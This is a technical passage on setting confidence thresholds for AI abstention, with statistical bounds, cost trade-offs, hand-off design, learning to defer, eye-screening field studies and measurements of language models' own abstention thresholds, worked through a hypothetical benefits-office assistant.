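A maximum error rate is also difficult to apply because the office can measure the rate only on a sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method therefore requires a statistical upper bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, to stay within the target. The user chooses a target r* and a small probability δ, and the method looks for the threshold with the highest coverage for which the true selective risk exceeds r* with probability below δ.

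*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) apply the same idea to language models. Like the 2017 method, both use the score only for ranking.

1. Staff collect recent questions with known correct replies that nobody used to build or tune the assistant.
2. They run the assistant on every question without the gate and record its score and whether it was right.
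3. The office chooses a target, such as a selective risk of 3 percent, and a value for δ, such as 5 percent. It also lists the thresholds it will try, from strict to lax.
4. At the strictest threshold, staff count the answers n and the errors k and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. If the bound is within the target, they move to the next threshold. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passed, this model and score cannot meet the target on the available evidence.

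The usual bound in step 4 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed would be less than 5 percent.

At a threshold of 0.95, the assistant made 10 errors in 500 answers. The observed error rate is 2 percent, but the upper bound is about 3.4 percent, so the threshold fails a 3 percent target. With 500 answers, the assistant could make at most 8 errors and still pass. If it gives 400 answers with 5 errors at a threshold of 0.97, the bound is about 2.6 percent and the threshold passes, but the assistant hands off 100 more questions per 1,000.

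More data reduces this extra caution. Forty errors in 2,000 answers is also 2 percent, but the bound is only 2.6 percent. With fewer than 99 answers, no threshold can be shown to meet a 3 percent target, even if every answer is correct.

A cruder bound adds more caution. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simple formula

b = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which comes to 7.5 percent for 10 errors in 500. Dong and Shinnou's results show how much this matters. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, of which it got 8.8 percent wrong without a gate, and repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. With a target of 5 percent, Hoeffding's bound found no acceptable threshold in any of them. The Clopper–Pearson bound found one every time, and the system answered 62 percent of the questions.

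If the office tries many thresholds, a bad one may pass by luck. One solution is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 10 errors in 500 would rise to about 4.5 percent. Geifman and El-Yaniv need a smaller correction because they search by repeated halving, which tests about 13 thresholds for 5,000 cases.

The fixed order in steps 3 to 5 makes the correction unnecessary, because the office can end up with a bad threshold only if the first threshold in the list that is truly too lax passes its test. The probability of that is at most 5 percent. The order has to begin at a threshold that leaves enough answers. *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests, left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers in its ImageNet experiment.

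Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the divided δ but use the undivided one in their experiments, citing the fixed-order argument. But their published pseudocode continues after a failure and returns the last threshold in the list that passes. The fixed-order argument does not cover this procedure, so an office should add the stopping rule.

In their results for Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, on common-sense questions, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold for a 5 percent target in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, the average error rate on new questions was 5.5 percent, above the target. When a target is nearly out of reach, the samples on which a threshold passes tend to be those where the model happened to make unusually few errors. A team that keeps drawing new samples until a threshold passes therefore loses the guarantee.

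All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the checked ones. If the benefits rules change, the 3 percent bound, which was calculated from last year's questions, may not hold for new ones.

### What the guarantee costs

In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) compared several ways of choosing a threshold to keep the error rate at or below 15 percent. They randomly split each dataset 100 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. The following results are for LLaMA-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions.

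| Basis for the threshold | Splits in which test errors exceeded 15% | Coverage | Share of right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 72% | 62.0% | 88.9% |
| Limit on the average | 20% | 58.7% | 86.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 2% | 47.8% | 72.7% |
| Hoeffding bound | 0% | 41.2% | 63.8% |

Choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error rate met the target failed in most splits, because this method tends to pick thresholds that have few errors by chance. Choosing the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound almost always worked, but it withheld 27 percent of the model's right answers, compared with 11 percent for the first method.

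*LEC* (2025) uses the limit on the average, a method close to conformal prediction. Conformal methods use cases with known answers to set limits that hold for new cases from the same source. They usually return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A claimant needs one answer, so *LEC* limits errors among single answers instead. For a target α, each released error counts as 1 − α and each released right answer as −α, and the expected total must not exceed zero. With a 3 percent target, it takes just over 32 right answers to offset one error.

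This rule keeps more answers than a confidence bound because it controls errors on average over many possible samples. But the office draws only one sample, and that sample may produce a threshold whose error rate is above the target. Whether the office can accept a 20 percent chance of that depends on whether the 3 percent target is a legal limit or a rough aim.

Lin and Dong also propose their own version, meant to exceed the target less often. Its selection rule, as printed, requires every stricter threshold to pass with a fixed margin. At a 15 percent target, a threshold that releases only one answer cannot meet that margin, even if the answer is right, so no threshold can qualify unless many answers tie for the highest score. Their reported results for this version therefore need checking, but the comparison in the table does not depend on them.

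The share of right answers that are released matters because a bound on selective risk does not limit needless abstentions. At a threshold of 0.97, the benefits assistant meets its 3 percent target but withholds 600 of the 1,000 answers, including 458 right ones. Of the 350 withheld answers that scored 0.80 or more, 91 percent are right, which is above the break-even accuracy of 0.80. Withholding them is over-abstention by the office's own costs, and it raises the total cost from 880 to 1,250.

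The office may still have good reason to insist on its 3 percent target. But if the score is calibrated and a hand-off costs 2, a threshold of 0.97 makes sense only if an error costs about 67. If the people who set the cost of an error at 10 find 67 absurd, the target is too strict.

Readers need to check how each paper measures lost answers, because "power" has two meanings in this research. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of right answers that the system releases, as do Lin and Dong. Dong and Shinnou use it for coverage, the share of all answers that the system releases.

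Wang and colleagues also count power as zero in any trial where the error rate exceeds the target. On commonsense questions with a 15 percent target, they report a power of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.36 higher than with an earlier method, Conformal Alignment. For Vicuna-13B, they report higher power with Hoeffding's bound than with Clopper–Pearson, even though Hoeffding's bound is always looser and so cannot release more right answers on the same data. The difference almost certainly comes from the zeros, since the less cautious Clopper–Pearson threshold exceeds the target more often.

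Their tests with less data show the same extra caution as the office's example. On trivia questions with a target error rate of 15 percent, the average error rate was 12.6 percent when they used half the data to set the threshold and 10.2 percent when they used only a tenth. The system could have answered more questions and still met the target.

### Separate thresholds by class

One reason to use different thresholds for different types of question is that errors differ in cost. A wrong reply about opening hours might cost the benefits office 4, and a wrong appeal deadline 40. If a hand-off costs 2, the break-even accuracy is 0.50 for opening hours and 0.95 for appeal deadlines. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the cost of abstaining vary from case to case.

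A single threshold can also fail because the same score can correspond to different accuracy on different topics. Suppose that answers about payment dates scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 are right 92 percent of the time, while answers about a recently changed rule scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 are right only 65 percent of the time. Even if errors on both topics cost 10, a single threshold of 0.80 withholds the more accurate payment-date answers and releases the less accurate answers about the rule. *Why LLMs Need Reject Options*, a blog post by a researcher who works on image classifiers, makes this case against single thresholds. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) presents a method that learns a separate rejection threshold for each class.

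An overall guarantee can hide such a difference, because good results on a large, easy class can offset bad results on a small one. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) sets a stricter standard for classifiers. If the classifier that sorts the office's post had a target of 95 percent, at least 95 percent of the letters it files as appeals would have to be appeals, and at least 95 percent of the real appeals it files without abstaining would have to be filed as appeals. The same would apply to every other category. Staff can check the second condition only on letters already sorted by hand, and the threshold has to depend on something known when the classifier decides whether to file a letter, such as the predicted category.

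The main argument against separate thresholds is that they need more data. Ten errors in 500 answers give an upper bound of 3.4 percent on the error rate. If the same answers fall equally into five types, with two errors each, the observed rate in every type is still 2 percent, but the bound rises to about 6.2 percent. An office that demanded the same guarantee for each type would withhold far more answers, mostly because it had checked too few of each type. Starting with two or three groups that clearly differ in cost or accuracy, and dividing them further as checked answers accumulate, is usually better.

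Limits on workload can also vary by class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a model with separate limits on the abstention rate for positive and negative cases. The office could use a similar limit if only two of its caseworkers were qualified to handle appeals.

### When a higher threshold does not help

Raising the threshold makes the system abstain on a band of cases it previously answered. Accuracy on the answered cases (selective accuracy) rises only if the system was less accurate on that band than on the cases it still answers, because the old accuracy was a weighted average of the two. More generally, Doku (2026) states in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition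 an inversion zone.

The theorem is simple, and Doku's experiments are more informative about when the condition fails. One experiment used 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. The system predicted how a user would rate a film, and it was more confident when it had seen more ratings for both the user and the film. Doku measured the typical error, in stars, after removing the least confident predictions.

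For users who were new to the system, 25 percent abstention reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012. But when Doku trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10 percent abstention and then rose to 1.035 at 25 percent, which was worse than answering everything. A count of past ratings reflects how much data the system has, but not whether tastes have changed since.

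The same could happen at the benefits office. If the confidence score depended on how many similar questions the assistant had seen, it would stay high for housing payments after the rules changed, because claimants have always asked about them. A higher threshold would then make the assistant abstain on rare questions that it gets right, while it continued to give outdated answers about housing payments.

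Doku tried to fix the film system by resetting its thresholds on recent data. The average error at 15 percent abstention was 1.032, slightly worse than the 1.028 without the change, because a new threshold cannot correct a bad ranking. Better scores helped. The error at 25 percent abstention was 1.018 with a score based on how recently the user and the film had received ratings, and 1.001 with a score based on disagreement among five separately trained models. A score that combined recency with the old counts did worse than the counts alone.

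These differences are small, and nearly all the evidence for this kind of failure comes from one dataset. Doku also ran no live experiment. Still, the theorem leads to an easy check. Before using a gate, a team can divide cases with known answers into bands by score and see whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. If accuracy falls between bands, the score may only need work. In online advertising data, a hand-made score produced a low-confidence group whose users bought more often than those in the middle group, 9.3 against 6.9 percent. A standard statistical model trained on the same information put the groups in the right order.

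Even when a confidence score ranks cases well, the best threshold depends on the costs of error and abstention. Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. At a threshold of 0.80, it handled only about 3 percent of the cases automatically and was right on 93 percent of them. Suppose that a wrong assignment costs five times as much as a manual review, so that the system must be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The 424 cases that scored between 0.65 and 0.82 were right 86 percent of the time. Handling them automatically would cost an average of 0.7 reviews per case in errors, while abstaining would cost one review per case. A threshold of 0.65 would therefore cost less than one of 0.80, even though accuracy on the cases handled automatically would fall to 89 percent.

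## Building "I don't know" into the output and the hand-off

The benefits office set the penalty for a hand-off at 2, but it can change that figure by changing what the assistant passes on and who receives it. If the assistant attaches the note "partner's income missing", a caseworker can deal with the question in a few minutes. A caseworker who sees only "no result" has to start from the beginning, and a claimant who sees only an apology may give up. Because the break-even accuracy depends on the penalty for abstaining, these design choices also affect where the threshold should be.

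### What an abstention should contain

A program that receives the assistant's output has to recognize an abstention without interpreting the text. The simplest way to do this is with a status field, separate from the answer field, with the values "answered", "abstained", "refused" and "failed". The last two values keep policy refusals and technical faults out of the abstention count. An abstention also needs a reason, a note of what would resolve the question, and a named fallback.

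For the claimant who asks whether she will keep her housing payment after her partner moves in, the output might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | abstained |
| Answer | empty |
| Reason | ambiguous question |
| What would resolve it | the partner's weekly income |
| Fallback | ask the claimant; after one day without a reply, the housing caseworkers |

The answer field stays empty so that no program can send the withheld answer by mistake. The office keeps that answer in its stored record.

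Four reasons cover most of the assistant's abstentions, and each one suggests a different first step.

| Reason | Example | What would resolve it | First fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The claimant leaves out her partner's income | The missing fact | Clarifying question |
| Missing evidence | The assistant finds no rule on payments during a stay abroad | The text of the rule | Search of more documents |
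| Unfamiliar input | The question concerns a payment introduced last month | Knowledge of the new payment | Caseworker |
| Conflicting sources | A leaflet and a newer circular give different deadlines | A decision on which one applies | Caseworker, who can also have the leaflet withdrawn |

The confidence score cannot identify the reason for abstaining, since any of the four reasons could produce a score of 0.62. The assistant needs separate checks, such as whether the search found any documents, whether two of them give different dates, and whether the question includes every fact the rule depends on. Developers can also ask the language model for the reason, but its answer may be plausible and wrong, so staff should check a sample.

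The *Reject Policy Guide* for Calibrated Explanations, an open-source Python library, describes a working format for reporting a classifier's rejections. The library marks rejections in a separate field and can return the prediction as well. It also records two reasons for rejection, based on the set of plausible labels that a conformal method returns. If a letter to the benefits office could be either an appeal or a change of address, the set contains both labels and the library counts the letter as ambiguous. If no label fits, the set is empty and the library counts the letter as novel.

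The second code, which reports a novel case, can be wrong. With two possible labels, the library uses a hinge score by default, normally one minus the label's probability. If the cut-off admits only labels with a probability of at least 0.70, a case split 0.60 to 0.40 produces an empty set. The library would then report the case as novel, although it is ambiguous. The code would also miss any novel case in which the model gives one label a high probability.

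The claimant should see the same information in plain words. A poor message to the woman asking about her housing payment would be:

> Sorry, I can't help with that. Please contact the office.

She cannot tell from this whether her question broke a rule, whether rewording it would help, or that a single fact would settle it. A better message would be:

> I can't tell yet whether your housing payment will change, because that depends on your partner's income. If you tell me what he earns a week before tax, I can check. Or I can send your question to a caseworker, who will reply within two working days.

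The better message leaves out any guess about the outcome, because even a hedged guess would count as an answer. The office also has to be able to keep its promise of two days.

### How the rest of a system can undo an abstention

Developers often make a language model fill in a fixed form so that other software can read the result. If the form has an "entitled" field that accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to pick one even when the two are equally likely. The field therefore also needs to accept "undetermined", and the model needs instructions on when to use it.

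An empty value can cause worse damage later in the system. In many programming languages, a test such as "if entitled" treats an empty value as false. A program that sends an approval letter if the claimant is entitled and a rejection letter otherwise will then reject every claimant on whose case the assistant abstained. In the earlier two-threshold example, wrongly telling a claimant she is not entitled is the worst mistake, with a penalty of 20. It would not show up as a wrong answer, because the assistant gave no answer. The program should read the status first and stop if it does not recognize it. Before launch, staff can run a deliberate abstention through the whole system and see which letter comes out.

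Calibrated Explanations has several smaller traps of this kind, most of which its manual points out. If the library accepts none of the cases in a batch, the error rate field contains 0.0, and a second field marks the rate as undefined. A dashboard that reads only the first field would show a zero error rate for a classifier that answered nothing. If developers ask for explanations of the accepted cases only, the returned list is shorter than the one they sent, and a program that matches the two by position will attach results to the wrong people. Rejection is also off by default. One example in the manual, meant for audit logging, records the rejections but still uses every prediction. That is reasonable for an audit, but a team that copied it into a live service would be using predictions the library had rejected.

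Performance targets can undermine abstention even when the software works correctly. If managers require the assistant to settle 88 percent of questions without a caseworker, the threshold has to fall from 0.80 to 0.60. On the earlier figures, this means 1,300 fewer hand-offs and 370 more errors per 10,000 questions. Avoiding the hand-offs saves 2,600 and the extra errors cost 3,700, but the target measures only the saving. A target for how long a claimant waits for a correct reply, from either the assistant or a caseworker, would reflect both.

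Counting every abstention as a success would be just as misleading. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models handling incomplete medical cases, treats a deferral to a clinician as a non-decision because no clinically validated standard exists for when to defer. This avoids rewarding needless deferrals but also gives no credit for necessary ones.

### Comparing the fallbacks

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* also separates asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician, two actions that many evaluations combine. Mistakes in each action have different consequences. A premature decision can produce an unsupported diagnosis, a useless question prolongs the exchange, and a needless deferral delays care or adds to a clinician's workload. Separating asking from deferring revealed differences between models that a single category of abstention had hidden. The cases were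 synthetic, so the results do not establish which action would serve real patients best.

For the benefits office, the main options compare as follows.

| Fallback | Works best for | Needs | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Ambiguous questions | A specific missing fact that the claimant knows | No reply, or a reply that settles nothing |
| Retrieval | Missing evidence | A current, dated collection of documents | An outdated rule appears first |
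| Larger model | Hard questions on familiar topics | Its own score and threshold | The same error, with higher confidence |
| Human | Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting sources | Time, the case file and authority to decide | A long queue, or a reviewer who is no more accurate |

A clarifying question is cheap only if people answer it. Suppose asking costs 0.5 in time and annoyance. If the claimant supplies the missing fact, the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, which leaves an expected error cost of 0.5. Otherwise the question goes to a caseworker at a cost of 2. If 60 percent of claimants give a useful reply, the expected cost is

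0.5 + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.6

which is less than the 2 for an immediate hand-off. If only 20 percent do, the cost is 2.2, and the assistant should have gone straight to the caseworker. The two options cost the same when a third of claimants reply usefully.

A larger model needs to be tested on the questions the smaller one declined to answer, because its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them. It might be right on 95 percent of all questions but only 70 percent of these, which is below the break-even accuracy of 80 percent. It can still help if its confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since both may have learned from the same outdated web pages.

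An assistant that abstains because it can't find a rule may search more widely and find two conflicting versions, which gives it a new reason to abstain. Any chain of fallbacks therefore needs a last step. At the benefits office, the assistant could run one more search or ask one question, then pass the case to a caseworker whatever the result.

### Learning to defer

An ordinary gate considers only how likely the system is to be right, with at most an adjustment for the caseworkers' average error rate. Learning to defer makes that adjustment separately for each case. If p is the probability that the assistant is right about a question and q the probability that a caseworker would be, the assistant should defer when

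q − p > C_a / C_e

With an error cost of 10 and a hand-off cost of 2, the assistant defers if the caseworker is more than 20 percentage points more likely to be right. Suppose the assistant has a 70 percent chance of being right on each of two questions. The first is about a payment date, which caseworkers get right 98 percent of the time, so the assistant defers. The second is about a new rule that nobody has trained the caseworkers on, and they get it right 75 percent of the time. The assistant answers this one because the caseworkers' 5-point advantage is too small to justify a hand-off.

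In the second result, the claimant gets an answer with a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Under the rule, this is the better of two poor options. An office that considers both unacceptable needs a third option, such as a specialist in the new rule or a minimum accuracy below which the assistant never answers.

To learn such a rule, developers need past cases with the model's prediction, the human's answer and the correct answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a simple version for detecting whether an animal was present in photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their system defers when the model's score falls between two limits. They tried many pairs of limits on past photographs and looked for the pair that gave the highest combined accuracy of model and human at an acceptable rate of deferral.

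On the data Bondi and colleagues used to choose the limits, individual volunteers were 96.1 percent accurate and the model 97.2 percent. Choosing perfectly between the two for each photograph would have raised accuracy to 99.4 percent. Bondi and colleagues chose to defer about 1 percent of photographs. On the test photographs, the model was right on 97.8 percent of those it kept and only 57.7 percent of those it deferred. They estimated that review would take people at most three hours a month, compared with 302 hours to look at everything.

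A person's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines this with CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy drifts over a working week. An ordinary learning-to-defer method passed cases to the radiologist at an almost constant rate. The paper's method, which also uses the radiologist's recent record on each finding, deferred more cases when the radiologist was accurate and fewer as the radiologist tired.

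The researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the experiment does not show how much real hospitals would gain. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which might take weeks at the benefits office. Auditors of such a system should expect coverage to vary during the week even if the model and the mix of cases stay the same.

Eye screening results from real patients' images show why both accuracies matter. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, describes a test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. Human first-stage graders had identified 96.4 percent of active cases of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease, and the systems identified between 95.8 and 99.5 percent. The systems marked between 23 and 74 percent of visits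 as positive, and in the workflow the review describes, every positive case goes to a human grader. Across the 2.2 million people England screens each year, the system that marked the fewest visits as positive would remove about 1.7 million visits from the human queue, while the one that marked the most would remove only 572,000.

The test shows that systems with similar sensitivity to serious disease can create very different amounts of work for human graders. It does not evaluate learning to defer, because the workflow uses a fixed rule. A learned rule would need the accuracy of both the system and the graders on each kind of image.

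### What to tell the person who takes over

Learned deferral usually relies on old human answers, which people gave without knowing that a machine had passed them the hard cases. Bondi and colleagues tested whether knowing this changes how well people do. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that the model had deferred. For a quarter of the photographs, participants got no information about the model. For the others, they saw a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

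Participants were 58.4 percent accurate with no information and 61.9 percent accurate when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who saw the note inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not test this explanation.

Showing people the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent on average, whether or not the note was present. Compared with no information, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction had less room to help. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure.

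These figures imply that the harm from showing withheld answers depends on how often those answers are right. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the answers would help on balance once more than 63 percent of them were right (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) = 0.63). In the benefits office's check of 1,000 past questions, 141 of the 250 answers withheld at a threshold of 0.80 were right, or 56 percent. On this evidence, caseworkers should see the question, the reason for the abstention and any documents the assistant found, but should see the withheld answer only after drafting their own.

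Benefits questions are very different from blurred photographs, though, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other data or more expert reviewers. Two experts who had worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. The note helped both, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently. An office can cheaply run its own test by showing caseworkers the withheld answer on a random half of hand-offs and comparing accuracy between the two halves.

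The experiment also supports measuring caseworkers' accuracy on handed-off questions instead of everyday ones. Volunteers who labeled ordinary photographs were right 96.1 percent of the time, while participants who saw deferred photographs did only slightly better than guessing. The two groups were different people and the photographs were specially selected, so the gap is not a precise measure of difficulty.

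### What abstentions cost in eye clinics

The best-known field evidence on the drawbacks of abstaining comes from Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Before the system was introduced, nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

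Google's medical AI rejected images whose quality fell below a threshold. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, it rejected more than a fifth of all images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses believed some of the rejected images showed no disease, and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit them.

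Slow uploads at the clinics also kept patients waiting. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. A lower quality threshold would not have shortened that delay.

This threshold applied to image quality, so it probably worked like the separated rejector described earlier and left no withheld grade to compare with the nurse's opinion. Image quality is also partly a matter of judgment. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that whether a clinician can grade an image may depend on the clinic's equipment and the clinician's experience. In a later study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two specialists assessed every image, and the researchers counted an image as ungradable if the specialists disagreed about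 it.

The Thai team reduced the burden of rejections on patients by changing the fallback, without needing a different threshold. The team had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patients' medical records, instead of automatically referring those patients. According to Beede, this helped confirm that a referral was necessary and spared patients needless travel, missed work and anxiety.

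In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later and larger study at nine Thai primary care sites, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report that the program referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients, or 31.5 percent. This figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many came from abstentions. Retinal Physician says that the system rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images on quality grounds, but does not explain the range. If it reflects differences between clinics, better lighting or training at the worst sites would probably help more than a new threshold for all of them.

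The same study compared the system with the regional specialists who re-read every image. The system detected 91.4 percent of vision-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8 percent, with almost the same false-alarm rates. These are averages, and specialists may well do better on poor images, but the gap is a reason to measure the accuracy of a human fallback before treating it as the safe option.

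Rejection rates can be much lower. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a US trial of another eye-screening system that could grade the images of 96.1 percent of 900 patients. Achieving this in ordinary clinics takes work. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot in seven practices serving Pacific communities, where lay health workers learned to take the photographs. The software could not use inexact images, and some patients might have had to return for another session. Staff found the early period highly stressful and needed several weeks of support at the clinics, more than the project had planned.

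A hand-off also fails if the patient never reaches the next appointment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which AI screening identified 275 of 827 patients for referral. Of those told immediately, 51.5 percent attended, compared with 39.6 percent of those told later, after a human had graded their images. These patients had results that called for a referral, and people told only that their image was unreadable may behave differently. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a study in northern India in which researchers advised patients with ungradable images to visit the district hospital and telephoned them a month later to ask whether they had gone.

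The benefits office would face the same problem if its assistant ended each abstention with a telephone number. If half the claimants never called, and an abandoned question cost as much as a wrong answer, the average cost of a hand-off would be (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10), or 6. The break-even accuracy would then fall from 0.80 to 0.40, and a threshold of 0.80 would be far too high. But lowering the threshold to 0.40 would release some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. If the assistant forwarded the question for the claimant instead, the cost would return to about 2 and 0.80 would remain a sensible threshold.

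## Language models that are told or trained to abstain

The benefits assistant has an external gate, so the language model plays no part in the decision to abstain. The office could instead give the model an instruction such as "say you don't know if you are unsure", or use a model whose developer trained it to decline uncertain questions. Either way, the office would need no separate score, and the model could explain in the same reply what information is missing.

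The drawback is that nobody sets the threshold. A model told or trained to abstain tends to do so when its confidence is low, but how low depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. The office would have to find that level by experiment.

### Measuring a model's own threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Kumaran and four colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes such an experiment. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual knowledge, and gave each question one right option and three wrong ones. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to pick one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to its choice and calibrated these probabilities using another 1,000 questions. In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with abstaining as a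 fifth option.

GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 percent, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 30.0/43.4, or 69.1 percent, a small gain for so many abstentions. If it had abstained on 566 questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 63.7 percent. If it had abstained on all 363 questions that it got wrong when it had to answer, and on 203 others, its accuracy would have been 100 percent.

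The paper does not report how many of the 566 withheld answers would have been right. GPT-4o gave 637 right answers in the first phase and 300 in the second, which suggests that roughly 337 of the withheld answers, or 60 percent, would have been right. This is approximate because the model's original choice was still the most probable of the four options in only 82 percent of second-phase cases. Multiple choice also makes lucky guesses common, so an assistant that writes free text would probably withhold fewer right answers.

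The prompt also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the advice that "it's better to be safe than sorry". A neutral prompt would probably have led to fewer abstentions.

Whether GPT-4o abstained too often depends on the break-even accuracy. At the benefits office's figure of 80 percent, it was right to withhold a group of answers that were 60 percent accurate. But the answers it gave were 69.1 percent accurate, so it should have withheld those too. If a hand-off were half as bad as an error, the break-even accuracy would be 50 percent, and GPT-4o should have answered both groups.

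To estimate the model's own threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to its decisions. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the curve is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T)/τ))

where c is the confidence from the first phase, T is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and τ measures how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 77 percent and τ about 20 percentage points. At 97 percent confidence, the model would therefore still abstain 27 percent of the time, and at 57 percent confidence it would still answer 27 percent of the time.

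The 77 percent figure is uncertain because the paper's coefficients for a simpler curve, which ignores difficulty, give a T of 2.746/4.871, or 56 percent. Including difficulty barely improved the fit, so the two estimates should have been close. The evidence that confidence drives the decision to abstain is stronger. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as difficulty, the question's subject and wording, or the amount of relevant text the researchers found on Wikipedia.

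The same prompt had very different effects on other models.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained | Right among answers given | Right among withheld answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 59% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 66% |

The last column uses the same subtraction as before. The fourth column is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers; the paper's text gives 73.1 percent for Qwen instead. A fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained on roughly 30 percent of the questions, and Llama 3.1 70B on only 4 percent. If the benefits office replaced Qwen with DeepSeek and kept this prompt, its hand-offs would nearly double, even though DeepSeek is slightly more accurate.

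How often a model abstains depends on both its confidence threshold and how many questions fall below it. DeepSeek's threshold was about 74 percent, close to the published estimate for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek abstained far more often. Gemma's threshold was about 38 percent.

The researchers then used Gemma to test whether low confidence causes abstention or is only correlated with it. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference while running Gemma on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of them with the strongest shift toward low confidence and on 7.0 percent with the strongest shift toward high confidence. Between those two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, which implies that about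 half of the additional answers were right.

This is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. The researchers selected the high-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The activations they added may therefore have represented a tendency to answer as well as confidence, and adding that tendency would reduce abstention even if confidence had no effect.

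### Writing the threshold into the prompt

In the last phase, the researchers told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if the estimate exceeded a stated threshold. Otherwise, the model was to ask an all-knowing model for help, which counted as abstaining. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it did not apply the number as written. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

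stated threshold = 1.80 × c − 97.6

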